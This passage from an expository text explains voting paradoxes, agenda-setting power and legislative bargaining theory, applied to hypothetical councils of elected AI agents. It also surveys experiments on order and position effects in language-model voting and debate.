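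The rule protects the majority platform only from its exact opposite. Suppose the five voters also face three further issues on which they all say yes. The average majority rises to 80%, and 111111 easily beats 000000. But a candidate on 000111 would still beat 111111 by 3 to 2, because the two platforms differ only on the pool, the park and the bus line. To rule out defeat by any rival, Baharav and colleagues require a three-quarters majority on every issue, which few contested programmes would have.

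Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, describe two other conditions, both from Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé. One is that the voters are sufficiently similar. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if there are enough issues and every two voters disagree on less than a fraction √2 − 1 (about 41%) of them. This condition is strict, because two voters who answer at random disagree on half of the issues on average, and a single voter with unusual views can violate it.

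The other condition, single-switch preferences, holds if the issues can be arranged in a row so that every voter says yes to an unbroken run of issues starting at one end and no to the rest. Any question can be reworded to swap yes and no to make this work. Roughly, the issues run from left to right, and each voter accepts everything from their own end up to some point. When the condition holds, the platform that takes the majority position on each issue beats or ties with every rival.

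The strings 110, 101 and 011, which produced the new package 111 on an earlier council, satisfy this condition. If the second question becomes "Should the town cancel this project?", they turn into 100, 111 and 001. No majority of three voters with those views would therefore prefer another package to 111 as originally worded, although it is nobody's first choice. List's line-up of agents is a stricter condition. Any group that satisfies it also has single-switch preferences, because the issues can be ordered by where each one divides the line.

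Baharav and colleagues give a test for single-switch preferences that takes time proportional to the size of the table of views, so a computer could run it on a large electorate. They also show that whenever the condition fails, it already fails for some set of three voters and four issues, or four voters and three issues. A large table contains a huge number of such sets, so randomly chosen views almost never pass the test.

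### Estimates of how often it happens

Published estimates of how often this happens range from nearly zero to more than a quarter, mainly because researchers count different things. *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe* (Mbih and Valeu, 2016) treats every possible division of the voters among the strings as equally likely. For three issues and a large electorate, Anscombe's paradox occurs in 3.1% of cases. If the candidates always stand on 111 and 000, a majority agrees with the loser on each of the three issues in only 0.8% of cases.

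Gehrlein and Merlin (2021), in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, also study this strict version, in which the losing side has the majority on every issue. It cannot happen with two issues. They find that in a large electorate its probability with three issues never reaches 2%, however closely voters' views follow party lines, and with four it is nearly zero. They think it very unlikely that anyone will ever observe it in a real election that large.

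It is much more common for the winner to be on the minority side of most issues rather than all of them. Suppose voter 4 no longer wants the pool, so the views are 100, 010, 001, 011 and 111. E still wins by 3 to 2, but the majority now agrees with E only about the pool and with D about the park and the bus line. Mbih and Valeu put the chance that the winner is on the minority side of most issues at 17.2% for three issues, and they conjecture that it approaches 27% or 28% as the number of issues grows. Anscombe's paradox becomes rarer with more issues. In their simulations with 99 voters, it occurs in 1.8% of cases with five issues and 0.16% with eleven.

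The milder version probably deserves more attention, since voters whose agent overrules them on two issues out of three have a serious complaint even if it sides with them on the third. But all these estimates treat the voters' views as random and the platforms as given, so they are a poor guide to an election in which a developer studies the voters and then writes whatever platform will win.

### Packages that can pass

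When the package of issue-by-issue majority positions would fail a final vote, the town can look for a package that passes and still keeps most of those positions. In the example, 110 passes by 4 to 1, because voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with it on two of the three issues.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, asked how many majority positions a group may have to give up to find a package that avoids defeat. A voter who opposes a package supports its opposite, so at least one of any two opposite packages avoids defeat. If one package keeps about half of the majority positions, so does its opposite, and the group therefore has to give up at most about half.

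The exact bound is a little better. With *t* issues, there is always a package that at most half of the voters oppose and that changes at most (*t* − 1)/2 of the majority positions, rounded down. This allows one change for three issues, two for five and four for ten, so the package always keeps more than half of the majority positions.

The proof for three issues is short. Voters who want both the pool and the park support both 111 and 110, and voters who want neither support neither package. Voters who want exactly one of the two support only one package, whichever matches their view on the bus line. Adding the supporters of the two packages therefore gives the same total as adding the supporters of the pool and the park. At least half of the voters want the pool and at least half want the park, so this total is at least the number of voters, and at least one of the packages must have the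 support of at least half of them. In the example, 111 has two supporters and 110 has four, while the pool and the park have three each.

To prove the general result, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer consider all the packages that keep more than half of the majority positions. They multiply each package's lead (its supporters minus its opponents) by how many more majority than minority positions it contains, then add up the results. In the example, 111 has a lead of −1 and a multiplier of 3, while 110, 101 and 011 each have a lead of 3 and a multiplier of 1, so the total is −3 + 9 = 6. They prove that this total is never negative, so the packages cannot all lose. Unless the voters are evenly split on every issue, the total is positive and at least one package wins outright.

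No better guarantee is possible. Suppose there are five issues, five voters who each want a different one, and four voters who want all five. Each issue has the support of five of the nine voters, yet any package that approves four or five issues loses by 5 to 4, so the town has to give up two things that a majority wants. Other electorates need fewer changes. In an example from Fritsch and Wattenhofer with nine voters and seven issues, the guarantee allows three, but one is enough.

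They also measure the loss in matches between the package and the voters' views. Moving from 111 to 110 reduces the matches from nine to eight. With three issues, some package that avoids defeat always has at least five sixths as many matches as the issue-by-issue majority. For 999 issues, they show only that the best possible guarantee is between about 69% and 79%.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give an efficient method for finding a package within the guarantee, even for a long list of issues. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number of issues is odd and the voters are not evenly split on all of them, a simpler method also works. It draws packages at random for each permitted number of changes and repeats until one passes.

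Finding the package that passes with the fewest changes is much harder. Even deciding whether any package beats the guarantee by a single change is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in timetabling and route planning. Proposed solutions to these problems are easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in every case. The difficulty matters only when there are many issues. A laptop can check all 32,768 packages for fifteen issues, but a hundred issues produce far too many packages to check.

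It is also hard, in the same sense, to determine whether any rival platform would beat the issue-by-issue majority. Baharav and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because opponents would struggle to find a platform that defeats it. But in an election with only fifteen issues, a developer preparing an AI agent could try every platform.

Passing a final vote is a fairly weak test because voters only compare a package with its opposite. The package 110 passes by 4 to 1 against 001, but the voters would still prefer 111 to 110 by 3 to 2, just as they preferred Agent D to Agent F. The packages 101 and 011 also pass by 4 to 1, so somebody has to choose which of the three projects to drop, and each choice leaves a different voter with nothing they wanted.

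### Issues of unequal weight

So far every voter has cared equally about every project. If voters 1, 2 and 3 each care more about their own project than about the other two combined, all five vote for D, and the paradox disappears even though nobody has changed their mind about any project.

Some online voting guides, such as Smartvote, ask people how important each issue is to them. Baharav and colleagues add such weights to the theory. If all voters agree on the weights, there is still always a package that avoids defeat and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half of the total weight. They prove this but don't provide a fast method for finding the package.

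The guarantee fails if voters can weight the issues differently from one another. Suppose nine voters are deciding on a stadium and a footbridge, and each has 100 points to divide between the two issues. All nine want the footbridge. Four want the stadium and put 95 points each on it, while the other five oppose it and put 60 points each on it. The stadium has 380 points in favour and 300 against, so the weighted majority wants it. But every package that includes the stadium loses the final vote by 5 to 4, so any package that passes must go against the weighted majority on an issue that carries about 76% of all the weight. In a larger electorate that is almost evenly split over the stadium, this share can get arbitrarily close to 100% if voters put more of their weight on it.

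How bad this is depends on which majority is meant. Five of the nine voters oppose the stadium, so an ordinary vote on it would give the same result as the final vote on the package. There is a conflict only if four voters who care a lot should outweigh five who care less, and many people would reject that.

The problem is also much smaller when no issue dominates. If the heaviest issue carries a tenth of the total weight, averaged across voters, some package that avoids defeat agrees with the majority on issues carrying at least 45% of the weight. The rule of three-fourths still holds with individual weights if the average majority is calculated from the weights instead of the number of voters.

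## How can the order of votes decide the result?

The voters in the last town preferred Agent D to F, F to E and E to D, so the winner depended on which candidates stood. The same kind of circle can form among the agents on a council. Suppose three agents must choose one of three sites for a hospital, and their platforms are these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
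| Agent A | North | Centre | South |
| Agent B | Centre | South | North |
| Agent C | South | North | Centre |

A and C prefer north to centre, A and B prefer centre to south, and B and C prefer south to north. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Each agent's own ranking is consistent, but whichever site the council picks, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative.

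Councils often settle such a choice with a knockout, in which they vote between two options and the winner faces the next. The agenda is the proposals and the order in which the council votes on them, and the agenda setter is the agent that chooses that order. Suppose also that the agents vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the option it prefers in each pair without considering later votes.

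If the first vote is between north and centre, north wins and then loses to south. If it is between centre and south, centre wins and then loses to north. If it is between north and south, south wins and then loses to centre. The site left out of the first vote always wins, so an agenda setter can make any site win by saving it for the second vote.

### Four options and a jointly worse result

Each of the three sites is at least one agent's first choice. With four options, the order of votes can produce something worse. Suppose the town can buy a tram line from a cheap supplier (*x*), the identical line from an expensive supplier (*y*), a bus network (*a*) or a set of cycle paths (*b*). The platforms, from best to worst, are:

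- Agent A: *x*, *y*, *b*, *a*
- Agent B: *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*
- Agent C: *b*, *a*, *x*, *y*

The agenda setter puts *x* against *a*, the winner against *b*, and the winner of that vote against *y*.

| Vote | Sincere votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *x* against *a* | A for *x*; B and C for *a* | *a* |
| *a* against *b* | B for *a*; A and C for *b* | *b* |
| *b* against *y* | C for *b*; A and B for *y* | *y* |

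The town buys the expensive tram, although all three platforms rank the cheap one above it. The outcome is jointly worse, but it involves no drift, because every agent votes according to its ranking. The cheap tram lost to the buses in the first vote, so the council never voted between the two trams. If it had considered only those two, it would have chosen the cheap one unanimously. An agenda setter who wanted the expensive tram could get it by adding the buses and the cycle paths to the list and arranging the votes in this order.

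### Agents that look ahead

An agent that anticipates later votes starts from the last one and works backwards. In the last vote, *y* would beat *b* but lose to *a* or *x*. If the buses (*a*) reach the second vote, the agents are therefore choosing between *a* and *y*, because *b* would go on to lose to *y*. B and C prefer *a* to *y*, so *a* wins. If the cheap tram (*x*) reaches the second vote, the choice is between *x* and *y* for the same reason, and *x* wins unanimously. Whichever option wins the first vote, *x* or *a*, therefore wins overall. B and C prefer *a*, so the town gets the buses.

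Only C has to vote differently. In the second vote it supports the buses against the cycle paths, its first choice, because voting for the cycle paths would lead to the expensive tram, its last choice. Anyone who checks C's votes against its platform will see that this one departs from it, though C cast it for the sake of its principals. A mandate that requires sincere votes prevents C from voting this way, so the town ends up paying for the expensive tram.

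In a knockout where each option enters once, foresighted agents never end with *y*, whatever the order. Everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so anyone who prefers *y* to a third option also prefers *x* to that option, and *x* beats everything that *y* beats. Any sequence of votes that led to *y* could have led to *x* instead, and all three agents would have voted for that. More generally, foresighted agents never end a knockout with an option that another option on the agenda covers, meaning that the other option beats it and everything it beats.

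An agenda setter who knows that the agents look ahead can still give any one of them its first choice. If the agents vote on *a* against *x*, then the winner against *y*, then the winner of that vote against *b*, they choose *x*, A's first choice. If they vote on *x* against *y*, then the winner against *b*, then the winner of that vote against *a*, they choose *b*, C's first choice. The original order gave *a*, B's first choice.

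Foresight also protects the agents less under some other procedures. Many European parliaments take proposals one at a time and stop when one passes. Suppose the council votes first on *y*, then on *b* if *y* fails, and chooses between *x* and *a* if *b* fails too. The agents can see that *a* would win the last vote. A and C prefer *b* to *a*, so *b* would pass if the council reached it. A and B prefer *y* to *b*, so they adopt *y* at once, and the town buys the expensive tram even though all three agents reasoned correctly.

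### How far an agenda could lead

A budget has far more than four possible values. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey studied policies with two or more dimensions, such as spending on transport and spending on housing. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. The group votes on two policies at a time by simple majority, and everyone votes sincerely. McKelvey proved that if every policy loses to some other policy, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

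Usually, every policy can be beaten by some other policy. With three agents, an unbeaten policy exists only if their ideal policies lie on a straight line. With more agents, the ideal policies must be balanced in a similarly delicate way on either side of a central point, and a small change in one agent's ideal can upset that balance.

Suppose Agent A's ideal is to spend 10 million on transport and 10 million on housing. B's ideal is 14 and 10, and C's is 10 and 14. The council starts at 11 and 11, close to a compromise, and votes on four proposals:

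| Current budget (transport, housing) | Proposal | Agents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 11 | 12.9, 12.9 | B and C |
| 12.9, 12.9 | 12.9, 7.2 | A and B |
| 12.9, 7.2 | 16.7, 11 | B and C |
| 16.7, 11 | 3.4, 11 | A and C |

The council ends at 3.4 million for transport and 11 million for housing. Every agent is now farther from its ideal than at the start. A's distance has grown from 1.4 million to 6.7 million, B's from 3.2 million to 10.6 million, and C's from 3.2 million to 7.2 million.

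The setter chose each proposal by drawing a line through two agents' ideal budgets, reflecting the current budget across it, and moving the reflection slightly closer to the line. Both agents are indifferent between the current budget and its exact reflection, so they prefer the slightly closer proposal. By repeating this with different pairs of agents, the setter can move the budget as far from the agents' ideals as desired.

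*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that the result also holds when preferences are not measured by distance. The result requires only that preferences vary continuously with policy and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, some order of votes can generally lead to almost any policy, including one that everyone ranks below an available alternative.

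The theorem describes which sequences of votes are possible. It does not predict that majority rule will be chaotic, as readers sometimes assume, because a council need not follow those sequences. To lead a council through one, the setter must know every agent's ideal, be free to propose anything and face agents that never look ahead. The setter must also keep control of the agenda, because after the fourth vote above, any agent allowed to make a motion could propose returning to 11 and 11, and all three would vote for it.

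Feld, Grofman and Miller show that moving the budget a long way is also harder than the theorem suggests. Their limit depends on the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A median line has at least half of the agents' ideals on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other side. If the yolk's radius is *r*, a winning proposal can be at most 2*r* farther from the yolk's centre than the budget it defeats. For the three agents above, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideals. Its radius is about 1.2 million, so each vote can move the budget outwards by at most about 2.3 million.

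When many agents have ideals spread fairly evenly around a centre, the yolk is usually small compared with their disagreements. An agenda setter then needs many votes to move the outcome far from the centre, but moving it towards the centre is much easier. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

The limit is tighter when agents vote with foresight. The budget at the yolk's centre beats every budget more than 2*r* away. Any budget that beats the centre must lie within 2*r* of it, and so also beats every budget more than 4*r* away. The centre therefore covers all budgets beyond 4*r*, and foresighted agents will not end a knockout with one of them if the centre is also on the agenda. In the example, this keeps their result within about 4.7 million of the centre, while the sincere agents ended 7.8 million away.

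### Councils where the order matters less

The order stops mattering if the options form a line and each agent likes them less the farther they are from its favourite on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In the hospital case, A and B have single-peaked rankings, but C does not, because it prefers south, then north, then centre. If C ranked centre second, centre would beat both other sites and win a knockout in any order, whether or not the agents looked ahead. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of agents is odd, the middle agent's favourite beats every alternative.

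A council can also create lines artificially by voting on one dimension at a time. Shepsle (1979) considered such votes in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, in reply to McKelvey. For example, a transport committee may change only transport spending and a housing committee only housing spending. On the budget council, the three ideals for transport are 10, 14 and 10, so the middle figure is 10, as it is for housing. Once the council reaches 10 for both, no permitted motion can pass. B and C would each prefer 12 for both, but no committee may propose changing the two figures together.

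The division into committees therefore helps decide the result, as the order of votes did before. Suppose one committee sets total spending and another sets the difference between transport and housing. The ideal totals are 20, 24 and 24, and the ideal differences are 0, 4 and −4. The middle figures are 24 and 0, so the council settles on 12 and 12 instead. Each arrangement is stable, but whoever decides what each committee controls chooses between the two budgets.

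Shepsle's remedy is also a form of issue-by-issue voting, the method that left the clinic council with unfunded projects. Separate committees can stop a budget from shifting from vote to vote, but they can't ensure that their decisions meet a consistency condition that links them.

### Experiments with human committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft for its members. They had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. As they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), preliminary meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine designed an agenda that led the club to the fleet they wanted.

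Plott and Levine couldn't isolate the agenda's effect from other influences in a single meeting, so they also ran laboratory committees. Members eliminated options through a sequence of votes and earned different amounts depending on which option survived. Because the researchers set these payments, they knew everyone's ranking and could predict where each agenda would lead. The researchers concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision, but said nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

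A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), points out that the experiments had severely restricted what members could say to each other. The experiments therefore left open whether an agenda has the same power over a committee that talks freely.

Other experiments have found weaker or different effects. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, gave each member a single bonus vote to use on any one of a known series of yes-or-no proposals, and let a chair choose their order. The order could in theory convey information about the chair's priorities, but members tended to spend the bonus vote on whatever they cared about most, and they earned virtually the same as they would have if nobody had controlled the order. However, each proposal was decided separately, so the chair could not use one option to eliminate another.

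In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy also had committees vote on a known series of separate proposals. Members formed coalitions that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had arranged the order to suit herself. So an early place on the agenda can help a proposal even when it isn't competing with another.

### How often majorities form a cycle

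If three agents each pick a ranking of three options at random, 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations (5.6%) form a cycle. With very many voters, the share rises to about 8.8%. Adding options raises it more than adding voters does. In a simulation with 25 voters and random rankings, the share of cases with no unbeaten option rose from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its model of preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows, even with only three people. The cycle may involve only options that have no chance of winning, in which case an agenda setter can do little to exploit it.

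Real preferences produce fewer cycles than random ones. A review of 37 studies covering 265 elections found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests, drawn from 84 ranked-ballot elections of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, had one.

Small groups are more prone to cycles. Andrew Myers analysed 10,354 non-political polls from the online voting service he operates and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A council of agents is likely to be small, and if it votes on whole packages, it will often have many options. But agents whose platforms line up from left to right may never form a cycle.

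Historical cases are hard to establish because we need to know how people ranked all the options, and the record usually shows only how they voted. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed a cycle behind the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Gerry Mackie, another political scientist, has disputed Riker's general claim that such paradoxes are common. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no good theoretical reason or solid evidence to support the hope that deliberation eliminates them.

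Published platforms could make cycles among agents much easier to detect. If the platforms are complete rankings, a computer can check every pair of options before the first vote. The same check would also help an agenda setter find the order of votes that suits them best.

### Order effects in language-model voting

Language-model agents that followed their rankings exactly would reproduce the knockout results above, because those results follow arithmetically from the rankings. It would take an experiment to show whether real agents look ahead to later votes, and whether the order changes how they vote. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 gives such agents fixed platforms and varies only the order of pairwise votes, but several vary something similar.

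The order of votes can affect the result when agents see earlier votes before casting their own. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) tested this with agents based on several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, which answered benchmark questions and voted for the best answer. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% of the time when they could. Some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for joining it. That can be sensible when a question has a correct answer, because other votes are evidence of what it is. An agent elected on a platform doesn't have this reason to follow the majority, and a council can prevent it from doing so by collecting the votes simultaneously.

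The order in which agents speak matters in some settings and not in others. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model in a debate with two weaker ones. The strong model's influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six possible orders. Early in the debates, all the agents leaned to the right if the Republican had opened and to the left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were usually about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, agents that spoke first ended up with schedules practically as good as those of agents that spoke later.

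The order of options on a ballot can also affect the result. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, had 180 agents choose among 24 city projects in Zurich, then repeated the vote with the list reversed. With LLaMA-2, the two collective rankings had a correlation of −0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. GPT-4's collective ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but it shifted noticeably when the projects kept their places and only their ID numbers were reversed. Projects at the top of the list had no general advantage, so whoever set the ballot could not have helped a favourite simply by putting it first. Each agent explained its choices convincingly, and the researchers could see the problem only when they compared the totals.

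Both of those models are now old, and people show the effect too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that in a more recent experiment on choosing songs, human participants had a stronger position bias than language-model agents. A council can also give each agent the list in a different random order, so that any bias towards a position doesn't favour the same option every time.

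Even a single model may produce the circular pattern of a majority cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a model asked to compare pairs of options many times may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The paper suggests that the model's answers mix several orderings, each internally consistent, much as a council's votes mix its members' rankings. The order of votes could therefore change the decision of an agent with no written ranking, even if it were the only member. Writing a complete ranking into its instructions would prevent this if the agent followed them.

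C's vote for the buses depended on working out what would happen one vote later, and agents may not always look ahead like this. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a benchmark for how often models find an insincere ballot that would improve their result, and how often they vote insincerely when it gains them nothing. It tests one ballot at a time, so it does not measure whether they look ahead to later votes.

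### When agents write their own procedure

An agenda also depends on how much time a council has, because a proposal that never reaches a vote leaves the status quo in place. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Andrew Hall of Free Systems with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a simulation in which this became a problem. Hall gave a group of agents powered by Anthropic's Claude models different goals and personalities, and a fixed pool of tokens to allocate in each session. Their combined demands exceeded the supply, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate, amend and vote on policies, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went.

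Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents eventually spent nearly all their plenary time amending procedures instead of passing policies. Their drafting became so hard to follow that they voiced concern about procedural weaknesses they could no longer track. Those weaknesses could matter a great deal on a council with a majority cycle, where a rule about which motion comes first can affect the result more than several votes.

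Hall's informal report describes one series of sessions in a few sentences. It doesn't compare different models or instructions, and the encouragement to write a constitution may explain much of the growth.

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran a more controlled exercise. In each of 40 sessions, a single language model played six or seven characters drafting a constitution for a community of AI agents. The sessions produced 627 clauses, about 16 per constitution. The researchers fixed the five phases of debate in advance, so the characters had little opportunity to rewrite the order of business. To test whether control over procedure overwhelmed Hall's agents, someone would have to run the same agents on the same agenda, with and without the power to amend the rules.

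## What can an agent gain by controlling the proposal?

A council can avoid the effects of voting order by holding a single vote, but someone still has to write the proposal. If one agent has the sole right to do so, the others can only accept its proposal or keep the status quo. That agent can therefore get a result far from what the council would otherwise choose.

### One offer and a bad alternative

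Suppose three agents are setting the town's spending on parks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their platforms are 30, 50 and 90, and each agent prefers figures closer to its own. Spending is now 20 and will stay there if no proposal passes. If every agent could make proposals, the council would settle on 50, because the middle agent's figure beats any other in a majority vote. But only the agent at 90 may make a proposal, and only one.

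The agent at 50 is 30 points from the status quo, so it accepts anything up to 80, which is equally far on the other side. The agent at 30 accepts nothing above 40. The setter needs one vote besides its own, so it proposes 80, or slightly less in case the agent at 50 rejects ties. Spending rises to about four times its old level, a figure on nobody's platform, although all three agents vote faithfully. The agent at 50 gains almost nothing from the change, even though its vote was needed to pass it.

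This model comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They had in mind local officials, such as a school superintendent, who put a budget to residents in a referendum. Their main finding is that the result depends heavily on what happens if the proposal fails. In the parks example:

| Status quo | What the agent at 50 accepts | Result when the agent at 90 makes the offer |
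|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |

When the status quo is 50, the setter has no advantage, because the agents at 30 and 50 would both reject any increase. If the status quo is between 50 and 90, the setter still can't raise spending, but it can prevent a cut by not proposing one.

Below 50, a lower status quo leads to higher spending. If spending fell to 0 whenever the council failed to agree on a budget, the setter could get its full 90, but with a status quo of 45 it could get only 55. The agent at 30 might nevertheless like the first rule because it sounds frugal. Romer and Rosenthal raised a similar objection to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies periodically justify their budgets from zero. They thought it could strengthen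 agencies whose budgets a majority would never allow to fall to zero.

They also proposed a test in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit based on their spending in 1916. Many districts had a limit of zero. If the model is right, those districts should spend more than similar districts with a high limit.

A setter from outside the council can do more damage. Suppose the head of the parks department makes the offer and wants as much money as possible, and the status quo is 0. The agents at 50 and 90 both accept anything up to 100, so 100 passes. All three agents prefer 90 to 100, so the result is jointly worse.

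The middle agent has the deciding vote in these examples because all three agents measure distance in the same way. With other preferences, the vote that the setter needs can belong to another agent. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge, and the deciding vote passes from one voter to another several times as the old bridge gets better.

The setter also has to know which proposals the others will accept, and published platforms supply much of this information. But publishing its platform could also help the agent at 50. If its mandate required it to reject anything above 60, and the setter knew this, the setter's best offer would be 60. The agent would have to reject 65 even though the alternative was 20. A human politician would find it hard to make that threat believable, but an agent could do so by publishing its instructions.

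A setter that can make several proposals in turn may do even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a setter that adapts each proposal to whatever has already passed. The setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead and it cannot commit to future proposals. This result applies to rich sets of options, such as ways to divide a sum or policies with several dimensions. It can't hold on the parks council when the status quo is 50, because no majority would vote for anything higher.

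A setter that might lose the right to propose can have reason to be more moderate. Suppose this year's figure becomes next year's status quo, and the agent at 30 will make next year's proposal. If 80 passes this year, the agent at 50 will accept anything down to 20 next year, so the agent at 30 can get its ideal of 30. If 60 passes instead, the agent at 50 will accept nothing below 40, so the agent at 30 can only bring the figure down to 40. A first setter that particularly dislikes ending up far from its platform may therefore ask for less at the start. Squintani's lecture notes in *Models of Elections* describe a model of this kind in which policy moves towards the middle member's position.

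### Dividing a fixed sum

On the parks council, the setter had to win over the agent in the middle. When a council divides money, any agent can complete a majority, so the setter can look for whichever one will accept the least money. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this situation in 1989.

Suppose three agents each represent a district, and the council has 9 million to divide among the districts. In each round, a random draw picks one agent to propose a division. The council votes on it immediately, without amendments, and two votes pass it. If it fails, there is another draw. The agents lose nothing by waiting, and each cares only about its own district's money.

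The simplest version ends after two rounds, and nobody gets anything if both proposals fail. One can solve it by starting from the end:

1. In the second round, the proposer can keep practically all 9 million, because the others would get nothing by refusing.
2. Before the draw for that round, each agent has a one-in-three chance of getting the 9 million, which is worth 3 million on average.
3. In the first round, an agent will therefore accept 3 million but nothing less.
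4. The first proposer needs only one other vote. It offers 3 million to one agent and nothing to the other, and keeps 6 million.

The proposer's district gets 2/3 of the money, its partner's gets 1/3, and the third district gets nothing.

The answer is the same if the rounds can go on forever, as long as the agents ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Let *v* be the amount, in millions, that each agent expects before a draw. The proposer must pay one partner *v* and keeps 9 − *v*. Each agent has a 1/3 chance of proposing and a 1/3 chance of being the partner, so *v* = (9 − *v*)/3 + *v*/3 = 3.

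In a larger council with an odd number of agents, *n*, the proposer has to buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes, each for 1/*n* of the money. The proposer's share falls from 2/3 with three agents to 3/5 with five, and approaches half as the council grows. If the money loses value with each delay, votes become cheaper and the proposer keeps more.

Now suppose all three platforms had promised equal shares. The division of 6, 3 and 0 would break that shared promise, and anyone checking the votes could see that the proposer and its partner had voted against their platforms. But if each agent had promised only that its own district would get at least a third of the money, all three could vote in line with their platforms and one district would still get nothing. The proposer and its partner would keep their promises by voting yes, and the third agent would vote no and lose.

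Agents that remember earlier rounds can sustain other divisions. According to Squintani's notes, five or more agents can sustain any division if they are patient enough. For example, they can maintain equal shares by punishing anyone who proposes something else. A majority rejects the offer, and the next proposer gives the offender nothing. With five agents, this can work as long as the money loses less than an eighth of its value with each round of waiting.

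The voting rule also changes how much the proposer can keep. If the 9 million requires a unanimous vote, the proposer must pay each of the other two agents 3 million and keeps only an equal share.

The first proposer gains less when another agent can amend the proposal. Suppose another randomly chosen agent may either send the proposal to a vote or make a rival one. By the formulas in Squintani's notes, the first proposer then offers 3.6 million to one partner and tries to keep 5.4 million. Half the time, the partner is chosen and sends the proposal to a vote. Otherwise, the excluded agent is chosen and makes the same partner a rival offer. The first proposer gets 3.6 million on average, compared with 6 million when nobody can amend.

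Publishing the order of proposers has the opposite effect. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first proposer may be able to take everything if the agents know who will propose next. Suppose A proposes first, B second and C third. If all three proposals fail, A's district will get 1 million, B's 2 million and C's 3 million.

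In the third round, C would buy A's vote for 1 million, since B's would cost 2 million, and keep 8 million. In the second round, A would therefore still settle for 1 million, so B would buy A's vote and exclude C. In the first round, C accepts almost nothing because it expects to get nothing later, and A keeps practically all 9 million. C is the weakest partner even though it has the best fallback of the three, and seeing why requires reasoning through all three rounds.

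### What human committees do

Proposers in laboratory committees rarely take as much as the Baron and Ferejohn model predicts. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) collected the data from majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018. In groups of three where delay cost nothing and members could not talk beforehand, proposers with some experience asked for 52% of the money on average, while the model predicts 67%. When delay was expensive enough to raise the prediction to 83%, they asked for 50%.

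The model predicts who gets paid more accurately. About 62% of proposals included only as many people as the proposer needed for a majority, and 85% of first proposals passed. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), the published version of that working paper, emphasizes these successes more. It also reports that after a failed vote, people retaliated against the proposer and the proposer's supporters. This contradicts the assumption that people ignore earlier rounds, and it may explain some of the modest demands, because a proposer who expects retaliation has more to lose if an offer is rejected.

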